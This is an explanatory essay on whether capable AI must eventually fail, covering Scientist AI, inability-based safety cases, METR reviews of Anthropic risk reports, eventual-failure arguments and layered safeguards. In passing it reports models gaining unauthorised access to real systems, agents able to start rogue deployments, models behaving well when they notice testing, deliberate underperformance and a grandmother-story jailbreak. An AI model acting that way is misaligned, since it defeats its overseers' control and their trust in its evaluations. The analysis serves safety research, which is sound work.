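- Operators can ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. A published election forecast can change how people vote, but a forecast for a world without the forecaster leaves no room for that kind of steering.

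The first reason holds exactly only if training is perfect, which it never is in practice. Bengio and colleagues answer that more computing power brings the network closer to the correct probabilities, so the system should become safer as it grows, whereas they expect AI agents to become more dangerous. This is a good answer to ordinary inaccuracy, but it is less convincing for a network that is accurate on nearly every question and systematically wrong on a few important ones, because that network's average error can also be small. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that agency could emerge in subtle ways and propose further measures against it.

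The 2025 paper sets out a research plan rather than a working system. Existing methods could generate weighted causal theories, but only short ones in specialised fields, and nobody had shown that the methods would work at the scale of the leading AI models. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. The plan's first product is a guardrail, which is less ambitious than a complete Scientist AI. It is an existing model retrained to estimate how much harm a proposed action could do, and it blocks the action if the risk is too high.

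### Inability arguments

Companies that build AI agents use a simpler version of the "cannot" position when they argue that their present models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of four kinds of argument a developer could offer. The others are that control measures are strong enough, that the AI is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The argument from inability covers an AI too unskilled to commit bank fraud, but a skilled AI with no access to the bank needs the argument from control measures, because someone might give it access.

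To make an inability argument, a developer has to list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe and identify, for each, an ability it would need. Tests then have to show that the system lacks that ability. The testers must try hard to get the best performance out of the system, using the tools and extra training that a determined user might add, and must have grounds to believe it is not underperforming on purpose. If the developer overlooks a way the system could cause a catastrophe, the argument fails even if every test is sound.

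The conclusion that an AI is unable to do harm also doesn't hold for long. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early safety cases will probably rely on this inability, but if progress continues, systems will eventually become capable enough to be dangerous. Developers will then have to argue that a capable system will not use its abilities to do unacceptable harm, and the stakes will be higher. They need a new argument for each new model, and may need one when an existing model gets new tools.

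METR is an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. In March 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe through misaligned actions by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). Misaligned actions are ones that go against what the developer intended. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or the discovery of dramatic new abilities. Evidence from public use is reasonable, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model.

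In June METR (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not determine an upper limit on its abilities from the results. A test can show inability only if it is hard enough for the model to fail. METR still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of other evidence, some of it supplied by Anthropic.

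In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skills to do harm unnoticed. Among its limitations, the report lists that these capabilities could be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

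In October, METR published its review of that part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but this was a best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

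A risk estimate that is low because a model's capabilities are limited can rise quickly as capabilities improve. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous aims and a 0.1 percent chance that a model with such aims could achieve them. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000. If the next model is just as likely to have dangerous aims but has a 10 percent chance of achieving them, the risk rises to 1 in 100.

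It can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI will take over AI research and speed it up. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that models now score too well on the company's best task-based tests in this area for the tests to reveal their limits.

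### The overlap between useful and harmful abilities

The skills that make an AI useful often also make it dangerous. An AI that understands how viruses infect cells could help design a vaccine or a weapon. The plant at Bhopal could have sold the same pesticide without its storage tank, but an AI company that removes its model's knowledge of biology has a worse product.

This objection is strongest against inability arguments, which depend on the AI being bad at something. Scientist AI is designed to understand the world but not to act in it, and Bengio and colleagues believe that much of the benefit of AI, especially in science, comes from understanding. Researchers could ask the system what each rival theory predicts for a set of possible experiments, then run the experiment for which the predictions differ most themselves. When people need an AI that acts, such as one that drives a car,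 developers can train it for that job alone. Bengio and colleagues think such narrow agents might be safe enough to use, though several could collude.

The reply works better for accidents than for misuse. A system that can only answer questions can still tell a terrorist how to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system estimate the chance that an answer leads to harm, and withhold the answer if the chance is too high. But this is the kind of added protection that Kletz wanted to avoid relying on. Anthropic already runs filters meant to block help with biological weapons, and The Next Web reported that they were off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months.

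### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good enough predictor can use it to build an agent. They write a short program that repeatedly queries the predictor for what a skilled agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds back the result. Although the predictor still has no goals, the combined system pursues one and can take any action the program can. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop themselves and note that a user could create it by accident.

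Companies have already turned language models into agents. A model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, according to Bengio and colleagues, but developers usually give it goals through further training. Even without that training, a surrounding program can use the model to pursue goals. Companies did this because agents are useful, so it can happen without anyone intending harm.

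The proposed defence is again a guardrail, which would block questions or answers that carry too much risk. It would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks, so that the system could not easily bypass it. This could work well where a responsible operator runs the system and keeps the guardrail on, but it gives no protection against someone who steals a copy of the system and runs it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

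The loop makes line 1 of the eventual-failure argument true again. The predictor alone may lack the means to do serious harm, but the predictor, the program and the person together have them. With many users and many years, the chance that nobody ever builds a dangerous version could become very small. That chance depends on how many people have access and how well the guardrails hold. Nobody has measured either, because the system does not exist yet.

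### Other developers

A company that gives up dangerous capabilities cannot make its rivals do the same. Joe Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". If that is right, the developer of a Scientist AI may lose customers to companies that sell agents, and the agents will still exist.

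Some people in the industry think holding back would itself do harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduced a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei hopes to raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and he argued that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. On this view, a company that chooses to build weaker systems gives up much of its influence over other companies.

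Bengio and colleagues agree that competition is dangerous and see global coordination as the only solution. They hope that a safer source of many of AI's benefits would make an agreement easier to reach, since countries would have less to give up by signing it. They also designed Scientist AI to be useful even without an agreement, as a guardrail on other people's agents and as a tool for research into safer ones. Rivals would still have to choose to install the guardrail, but they might do so for commercial reasons if it let them sell agents to cautious customers.

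The chemical industry gives some support to this hope. Chemical Processing recounts that many companies reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates within a year of the Bhopal disaster. But they did so after thousands of deaths, and the change could also save them money, since smaller stocks need smaller equipment. An AI company will seldom save money by removing capabilities.

### Relying on what an AI cannot do

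An AI that is safe only because it is weak fails Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, and its safety depends on a guess about what it cannot do. A chemical engineer can see that a tank is empty, but a tester infers that an AI lacks a skill from its failures on particular tasks. A cleverer AI may find a method that the tests did not cover.

Developers can be wrong about whether an AI lacks access to the means of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so such accidents seem to be rare.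 However, its first search had missed one of the four cases.

Defenders of the "cannot" position can reply that a model's aims are harder to check than its abilities. Testers can give a model a hard task and watch it fail, but a model that behaves well in a test may do so only because it has noticed that it is being tested. If a model is far too weak to cause a catastrophe, that weakness is better evidence of safety than anything now known about its aims. This advantage shrinks as models improve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the agents that these companies used internally. METR judged that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, meaning that they could have set themselves running outside their developers' control.

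This criticism applies less to Scientist AI than to an ordinary inability argument, because Scientist AI's safety is not supposed to depend on weakness. If training produced exactly what Bengio and colleagues intend, even a version that knew everything would only return probabilities, and it might pass the omnipotence test. But if the same system were put in a loop that carried out its answers, it would be only as safe as the goal its operator gave it.

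## The case that every capable system will eventually fail

Preventing an AI from doing harm depends either on its builders getting its motives right or on nobody ever giving it the means. Some people expect any such safeguard to fail eventually, and conclude that nobody should build an AI powerful enough for one failure to be fatal. Because they accept the whole eventual-failure argument, they have to explain why the hazard rate should never shrink towards zero, and their explanations differ a good deal.

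### From a list of accidents to a law

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, began his case with a timeline of past AI failures, published in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). The first entry is from 1959, when a program called the General Problem Solver failed to solve real-world problems. Later entries include a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983, an electronic assistant that responded to "call me an ambulance" by addressing its user as Ambulance, and a fatal crash of a self-driving car in 2016. The list leaves out hacking and includes only the first failure of each kind. *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2019) describes the list as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures.

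The 2016 paper drew a general rule from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." Joke-writing software will sometimes fail to be funny, AI doctors will make mistakes that no human doctor would, and a robot on Mars will misjudge the ground and fall into a crater. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can work in any field a person can, would fail in all these ways, and in new ways when these failures combine.

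The rule is easy to believe when the failure is a bad joke, but harder to believe when the failure is killing large numbers of people. An AI doctor that misdiagnoses a patient every week might still never poison a hospital's water supply. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also reported that the number of failures was growing exponentially, but the number of AI systems was growing too, so the trend does not show that each system was becoming less reliable.

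Yampolskiy himself recognises at least one exception in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He wrote that a program that only plays tic-tac-toe and never changes is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe", because people can check its source code. The rule must therefore depend on something that such a program lacks, such as complexity, learning or contact with the outside world.

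Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also made a broader claim, the "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system will eventually fail. People have picked locks, emptied bank vaults, escaped from maximum-security prisons, guessed passwords and bribed police officers. The two could not find one safeguard in thousands of years that had not eventually failed, and they wrote, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." They offered no proof, and Yampolskiy later called the claim a thesis.

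The advice to wait longer makes the thesis impossible to refute. If nobody has opened a vault in 200 years, defenders of the thesis can say that somebody will in year 201. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes a related asymmetry that the computer scientist Cormac Herley pointed out. People can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation can establish that it is secure. The thesis may still be true, but a long list of broken locks is weak evidence for it if no unbroken lock can count against it.

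*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) offers a better explanation of why safeguards keep failing: every claim that a system is secure assumes a particular description of the system and of what attackers can do. Even a mathematically verified protocol can fail, because an attacker may do something the description left out. So nobody can be sure a system is secure, but it doesn't follow that someone will break it. For that, Yampolskiy also needs attackers who keep searching and a flaw they will eventually find.

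He also argued that if an AGI is at least as intelligent as a person and can act in the world, making it safe resembles making a particular person safe, which he called the Safe Human Problem. Societies have tried laws, education, religion, punishment and oaths, and people still lie, steal and kill. The comparison challenges Yudkowsky's hope of an AI like Gandhi, since parents and teachers have never found a reliable way to raise a Gandhi. But parents and teachers work with a brain they did not design, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker conceded that changing an AI's source code is simpler in practice than redesigning a human through DNA. Their standard is also very strict, because it counts a person who occasionally lies as unsafe, even though most such people never kill anyone.

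Yampolskiy doubted that a Friendly AI would stay Friendly, even if builders did produce one. Some people raised to serve God give up their faith when they learn new things, and he thought a superintelligent AI might likewise discard its "soft spot for humans" as a bias. Yudkowsky would answer that such an AI, like Gandhi, would reject the change. The two disagree about whether a very intelligent AI would see its deepest goals as mistakes. Human converts are poor evidence on this question because people seldom have a single consistent set of goals.

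### Why zero failures is a different task

Yampolskiy's strongest argument, made with Spellchecker, compares AI safety with cybersecurity. When a hacker steals a credit card number, the bank issues a new card and tries to do better, so cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks. They argued that with a superintelligent AI the number has to be zero, because one failure could leave nobody to learn from it.

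A defence that can never fail must be far more reliable than one that can recover from failures. Suppose a bank faces a million attacks a year and stops 99.99 percent of them. A hundred succeed, and the bank refunds its customers. If a single success were fatal and the attacks were independent, the same defence would have almost no chance of lasting a year. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, it would have to stop all but about one attack in a billion.

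The need for zero failures also rules out the usual way of improving security. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends repeatedly finding ways to break a system and patching each flaw. Software companies similarly release unfinished products to volunteers and ask them to report bugs. Neither method works if the first serious bug kills everyone. Developers can still practise on weaker AIs, but they have to assume that what they learn will apply to stronger ones.

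Yampolskiy wrote that "there is no such thing as partial safety" for systems that could threaten humanity's existence. This all-or-nothing view leaves out failures short of catastrophe. A very powerful AI could make a small mistake first, such as sending money to the wrong account, and people might then find the fault that caused it. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman raised a version of this objection in June 2024, saying it was a big leap from an AI that does something unintended to one that destroys civilisation. Yampolskiy replied that damage is proportionate to what a system can do. But capability only limits how much damage a failure can do, and a given failure may do less.

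### A perpetual safety machine

In the same interview, Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligent AI to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considered as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He granted that developers might do a good job with the next few models, but AI systems keep learning, changing and interacting with people who want to misuse them. He said success would require writing the most complex software ever made without bugs on the first try, and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more. Fridman gave Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance that AGI eventually destroys civilisation as 99.99 percent, with many more nines.

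A perpetual motion machine is supposed to do work forever without an outside source of energy. Physicists can reject every such design without examining it because energy is conserved, so a machine that gives energy to its surroundings must run down. Engineers can list reasons why an AI might become less safe over time, but nobody has found a comparable law under which an AI has a fixed stock of safety that it must use up.

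The prohibition also applies only to machines that get no outside help. A grandfather clock loses energy with every swing of its pendulum but keeps going because somebody winds it. People can likewise repair an AI, test it and replace its parts, so it is more like the clock than a perpetual motion machine. It can also run for a century with thousands of minor bugs, as long as none of them leads to disaster.

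Yampolskiy argues that people cannot keep an AI safe indefinitely through regular maintenance, as they keep a clock running by winding it, because they will one day no longer understand how the AI works. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people can keep up with AI for a while, but that "at some point, the cognitive gap is too big", and an attacker needs to find only one way through. This is a serious argument about a less intelligent party trying to control a more intelligent one. It applies mainly to an AI that is trying to escape control, and it does not depend on the comparison with perpetual motion.

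Yampolskiy also put the burden of proof on those who think AI can be controlled. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they spend money on solving it, and he complained that nobody had done so for the control of AI. In the same paper, he quoted Yudkowsky's warning that calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every mind that anyone could design, so one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy presents mathematical limits on what people can verify about programs, but those limits don't measure how often a system fails. In a later interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, he said that somebody might find a mistake in one of his arguments.

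### A machine that never stops changing

Remmelt Ellen developed the comparison further in *Designing for perpetual control*. Ellen's example is a "perpetual learning machine", which changes its own internal workings in response to the world for as long as it runs. Each change opens up many possible next changes, so the machine can follow a vast number of paths. Ellen asks whether, if only a tiny fraction of those paths are safe for humanity, the machine won't eventually end up on an unsafe one.

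Ellen acknowledges that the likeness to perpetual motion is partial. A perpetual motion machine fails by stopping, whereas the learning machine would keep running but gradually lose its ability to work as its builders intended. No real machine would last for ever, and Ellen treats the endless one as an idealisation, much as engineers use a perfectly efficient engine to think about real ones. In practice the argument covers hundreds of years.

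If the machine wanders blindly, the argument is sound, because the hazard rate stays up and the cumulative risk climbs towards certainty.

But the proportion of possible paths that are safe equals the machine's chance of staying safe only if it picks a path at random. Nearly every possible sequence of steering movements would put a car in a ditch within an hour, yet most drivers get home because they watch the road and correct their course. The argument also assumes that each change does not become less dangerous as the machine and its operators learn, and that a machine on an unsafe path cannot return to a safe one.

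Ellen expects engineers to try to steer AI, but thinks they would fail because it would evolve. Ellen argues that if machinery makes its own replacement parts, some variants of its code and hardware will happen to create conditions that produce more copies of themselves. These variants will become more common whether or not anyone wants them to. Safety checks remove only the harmful variants they can detect, and the rest multiply. Machines can also be made and run in conditions that would kill people. Manufacturers melt silicon at about 1,400 °C, and computers don't need breathable air.

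Selection makes Ellen's case much stronger than random drift does, because it gives the changes a direction. The argument then assumes that variants arise, copy themselves and spread faster than the checks can remove them. Living things copy their genes with occasional errors, but a computer can compare a copied file with the original and reject it if one bit is wrong. Selection can also favour safety if operators discard every version that behaves badly, though only for faults they can see. Ellen says it is an open question whether the most stable parts of such a machine, including the code that controls it, could prevent dangerous changes elsewhere. The post states that control would fail but does not derive how fast.

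Readers raised other doubts. One commenter on *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, another of Ellen's posts, thought machines might leave Earth or live in symbiosis with biological life, as some species do with one another. A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* observed that humanity also never stops learning, so the same logic should doom it too. Ellen's setup suggests a partial answer. Making the air unbreathable would kill people but not machines, so people have a reason to avoid it that machines lack. This suggests that machines are more dangerous than people, but it does not show that machines must leave the safe paths.

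### Every crack must be closed

Greg Colbourn invoked Murphy's law by name in a 2023 post, *P(doom|AGI) is high*. P(doom|AGI) means the probability of doom if someone builds AGI, which he put at about 90 percent. He described four unsolved problems: giving an AI the right goals, making sure that training instils them, stopping people from misusing the AI, and keeping a world with many AIs and rival developers from ending badly. A method that helps with one or two leaves the others open. "All the doom flows through the tiniest crack", he wrote, and he thought that every solution would have to be watertight once AIs were more capable than people.

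He found many flaws in the AI of the time. Users had got a chatbot to explain how to make napalm by asking for the recipe as a grandmother's bedtime story. OpenAI had announced that its model GPT-4 was 29 percent better at avoiding certain bad behaviour, which he thought nowhere near good enough. He also rejected the idea of having AIs solve the problem, since people would first need an AI they could trust to solve it. Even a program that checked mathematical proofs of safety would run on hardware that a clever AI might tamper with.

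A commenter objected that Colbourn had assumed the form of the argument instead of defending it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk by listing things that would all have to go wrong and multiplying their probabilities. Colbourn listed things that would all have to go right. With invented numbers, the choice makes a large difference:

| Four independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance | Chance of doom |
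|---|---|
| Doom requires all four to go wrong, and each goes wrong with a 70 percent chance | 24 percent |
| Survival requires all four to go right, and each goes right with a 70 percent chance | 76 percent |

The commenter said that to justify the second form, Colbourn had to show that failing to solve any one problem would probably lead to doom even if people solved the rest. He had not done this for any of them. A similar argument by Nate Soares of MIRI also relied on several claims that all had to be true. These included that the values an AI ends up with would almost certainly leave no room for human survival, and that it would seek power over the whole world rather than pursue modest, local goals. The commenter called this "A Conjunctive Case for the Disjunctive Case for Doom".

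Colbourn answered that Carlsmith had also made an assumption, that people are fine by default, and asked why anyone should start there when dealing with something alien and much smarter than people. He thought it obvious that nobody was close to solving any of the four problems, and that a critic had to answer all of them. His first point is fair, since neither assumption deserves to be the default. But the commenter had asked for an argument that leaving the problems unsolved is fatal, and that does not follow from nobody having solved them.

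Another commenter objected that Murphy's law helps people prevent failures but doesn't tell them how likely failures are. The commenter agreed with Colbourn that a powerful AI with bad goals would exploit any weakness, but said this was different from claiming that any training method that could produce such an AI will produce one. Colbourn replied that he needed only the first claim, because every AI starts out with the wrong goals and the right ones are a tiny target. The commenter answered that developers aim at the target instead of choosing goals at random, and that an AI with bad goals early in training is too weak to do much harm. Colbourn responded that developers have to hit the target on the first try, and that they had so far missed it even with weak AIs.

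So the argument depends on how well developers can give an AI the goals they intend, and Murphy's law has no bearing on that. Near the end of the exchange, a commenter suggested opening with a milder claim, that people currently have no way to ensure that any given AI is safe. Colbourn endorsed it and suggested changing "safe" to "100% safe". Many people who think the risk is far below 90 percent could agree with the revised claim.

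### The doomed climber

Yampolskiy, Ellen and Colbourn all treat expected failure as a reason not to build. Cappelen and colleagues derived a stranger conclusion from it with their rock climber, who is certain to fall and wants chalk to help her climb higher. The argument does not require every higher fall to be worse. There may be spikes and pillows on the ground, so that a lucky climber survives a long fall and an unlucky one dies in a short one. It needs only these four premises about what to expect on average:

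1. **Certain Failure.** The AI will have a safety failure.
2. **Getting Worse.** The more powerful people expect the AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. **Comparison.** Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect it to have when it first fails.
4. **Common Decency.** People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

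Suppose that without safety work an AI fails after two years and kills 10,000 people, and that with safety work it fails after ten years and kills a billion. Anyone certain that these were the only two possibilities would refuse to do the safety work. The argument does not apply to most ordinary precautions, such as sterilising a scalpel or locking a front door, because they do not make future dangers worse.

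The obvious reply is to deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues call this optimism and note that a modest version does not help. If safety work only makes disasters less frequent, the next one comes later, when AI is more powerful, which is the danger described in the argument. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles to this.

The first argument, called bottlenecking, is that every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a physical switch, and that there is a practical limit to how reliable any of these can be. This is one of the better reasons to think the hazard rate has a floor. A designer can lower the floor by adding independent checks. If two independent checks each miss one fault in a thousand, together they miss only one in a million. But the checks are seldom fully independent, because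 the same people often write both.

The second obstacle is the perfection barrier. Hitting a bullseye that takes up a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the central tenth of the bullseye multiplies the difficulty by a similar factor. Doing damage doesn't require such precision. The third obstacle, equilibrium fluctuation, is a chance lapse in which the power to do harm briefly exceeds the power to prevent it, as can happen between Lex Luthor and Superman.

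All three obstacles give reason to expect that perfect safety will be hard to reach, but they don't establish a minimum failure rate. The dartboard analogy also assumes that the target keeps shrinking. If an AI cares about people and corrects its own aim, as Yudkowsky hoped, greater ability could make the target easier to hit.

### Nets, handles and later climbs

Critics can reject the second premise by appealing to mitigation. Even if the climber is sure to fall, a high fall into a net may do less harm than a low one onto rock. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the net also depends on fallible people, and that undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing in a stone, but removing them would take extraordinary precision, and nobody can bring back the dead.

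They add that mitigation could make matters worse by making the timing of failures more variable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the first failure. A failure certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If it is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9, the average wait is still five years, but the expected damage is 41 units. This holds wherever damage grows this steeply, but it is unclear why mitigation would make the timing of failures more variable.

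They concede that climbing with handles fixed to the cliff "could be a great idea", even if it takes the climber higher, because handles make her less likely to fall and give her something to grab on the way down if she does. Many AI safety measures resemble handles more than chalk. For example, a limit on how much money an AI can spend makes a costly mistake less likely and reduces the cost of any mistake that occurs.

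The third group of replies is what Cappelen and colleagues call holism, the view that the first failure is the wrong thing to focus on. People might learn more from a serious accident than from a trivial one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every later climb, and that counting on the benefits means gambling on effects nobody can predict.

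In their most revealing example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. The police can save only the village. If they do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, yet saving the village is clearly right. An argument based only on the size of the first disaster gives the wrong answer.

They respond that the example assumes the later attacks will happen whatever the police do. With AI, they say, nobody can be sure of a final catastrophe, because a superintelligent AI might ignore people the way people ignore ants. This is consistent with their first premise, which concerns a failure that kills 10,000 people. But it means they are certain only of a failure on that scale, not the end of humanity, and people could survive such a failure and change course.

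When the paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) still presented the argument as a surprisingly robust reason to re-examine the assumptions behind AI safety. Cappelen and Hawthorne also wrote with the philosopher Simon Goldstein about how humanity might survive powerful AI, and that work drew published replies. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argued that they had not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AIs would come into destructive conflict with people. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomed their method of assuming that AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might prevent it. Replying to critics in *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) defended several challenges to the hope that people will succeed in giving AIs human values, including the claim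 that AIs will form goals that conflict with human goals. This dispute is about what AIs will want, which the analogy of the climber who is certain to fall does not address.

### What to do about a certain failure

People who expect failure disagree about what to do, and Yampolskiy has changed his emphasis. In 2016 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker saw no conceivable way to enforce a ban on AGI, because computers were getting cheaper and someone might build the first AGI in a garage. They recommended getting most of the benefits from narrow AI, which does one job and cannot switch to another without a redesign. In 2024 Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "the only way to win this game is not to play it". In a later interview with Digital Disruption, he hoped that the heads of AI companies would hold back out of self-interest, but gave this only a small chance. He also admitted that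 a sufficiently advanced narrow AI may drift towards general abilities.

Ellen wants researchers to check the reasoning and, if it holds, to move their effort from controlling AGI to stopping it. Colbourn campaigned for a worldwide moratorium and was fairly optimistic about getting one, since his 90 percent estimate applied only if somebody built AGI. Cappelen and colleagues treat their argument as a puzzle. They listed policies that might follow if nobody can solve it: bans on some research, restrictions on hardware and a move away from some kinds of safety work.

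In a discussion of *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a reader objected that the climber analogy fits a halt very poorly, though a halt is the main safety measure that people such as Yudkowsky now argue for. A halt keeps the climber on the ground, so the third premise doesn't hold for it. A short pause that made developers confident enough to carry on would be more like chalk.

A permanent ban would itself be a security system, and it would have to work against every government, company and hobbyist for as long as computers exist. If every security system eventually fails, the ban will fail too. Colbourn worried that algorithms might improve until a single laptop could end the world, and hoped that a strong taboo would stop the research before then. Those who rely on Yampolskiy's thesis can defend a ban as a way to gain time, perhaps a lot of it. To defend it as permanent, they would have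 to explain why people can keep a ban from ever failing but cannot do the same for an AI.

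## The case that failures can be kept rare and recoverable

Safety engineers try to make serious failures rare and the rest repairable, without promising that a machine will never fail. People who apply this approach to AI accept that a capable system will probably fail at some point. They reject the fifth line of the eventual-failure argument, which holds that one failure is unacceptable whatever good the system does in the meantime.

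### Tolerable risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published guidance in 2001 that sorts risks into three bands. It suggested that ordinary workers should face at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, and that an employer should impose at most a 1 in 10,000 chance on the public. Below about 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer has to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

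A risk is tolerable in this sense if people put up with it for the sake of a benefit, as long as somebody keeps trying to reduce it. Even if the payments assistant is imperfect, its owner could make mistakes rarer by having a bookkeeper approve each payment, and recoverable by using a bank that can reverse transfers.

### How a numerical target works

Civil aviation has the best-known numerical target. American and European regulators expect any fault in an airliner's systems that could destroy the aircraft to have an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. They reached that number in three steps:

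1. Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse.
3. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible faults of this kind and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion.

The first two steps rest on measurement. The third divides up a total, and regulators acknowledged that they picked the figure of a hundred arbitrarily. Engineers check the result by calculating from the failure rates of parts and the way the parts connect, because flying one aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. Regulators also require that no single failure be able to destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is calculated to be.

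The Boeing 737 MAX showed how such a calculation can go wrong. A single faulty sensor could cause one of its flight-control features to push the nose down. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter this, so it did not class the fault as catastrophic. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet while Boeing redesigned the feature to compare two sensors.

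### Three safeguards that each miss 1 case in 100

Targets as low as aviation's are out of reach for any single safeguard, so engineers combine several. Suppose the owner of the payments assistant has three checks for fraudulent invoices: software that flags unusual amounts, a second AI that reads each invoice, and the bookkeeper. Each misses 1 fraudulent invoice in 100. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same invoice is

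1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose all three checks trust the same list of approved suppliers, and a fraudster has got onto it. If every miss happens this way, an invoice that gets past the first check also gets past the other two. Because of this common-cause failure, the second and third checks add nothing, and the chance of missing a fraudulent invoice is 1 in 100.

Even a small overlap in what the checks miss can cause most of the failures. Suppose that 1 fraudulent invoice in 1,000 exploits the supplier list and defeats all three checks, and that their other misses are independent. The overall chance of a miss is then about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher than in the first calculation, even though only a tenth of each check's misses are shared. Correcting the list would help a great deal, while adding a fourth check that used the same list would hardly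 help. Once the fraudster finds the gap, he will send every invoice through it, making misses more common. Engineers therefore need evidence, including from accident records, about how often safeguards fail together.

### A safety case for a robot company

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, applies this approach to RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write software for the robots. The top-level limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products built with the agent's help.

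The researchers divided that limit among kinds of harm:

- harm involving human malice: 1 in 20,000
- harm without human malice: 1 in 20,000, made up of
  - mistakes: 1 in 40,000
  - scheming by the agent: 1 in 40,000

The shares add up to the total because the researchers assign each possible harm to only one branch. If a harm has several causes, they assign it to the branch for its main cause, though they had not yet tested this rule on mixed cases.

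All these figures are allocations. The researchers list deriving the 1 in 10,000 limit as an open problem, and they mark the evidence for the new controls "to be gathered". The division is also unfinished, because they give harm through the robots' software the full 1 in 40,000 for scheming. That leaves nothing for harm the agent does directly, such as diverting the company's money to buy computing power.

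The proposed safeguards are worked out in more detail than the numbers. Every change to the software must match an approved request. Several tools test each change in an environment that the agent cannot alter, and a further check looks for an attack spread across many harmless-looking changes. Two people review anything relevant to safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. If bad code still gets through, physical limits that no software can override are supposed to stop the robot from hurting anyone.

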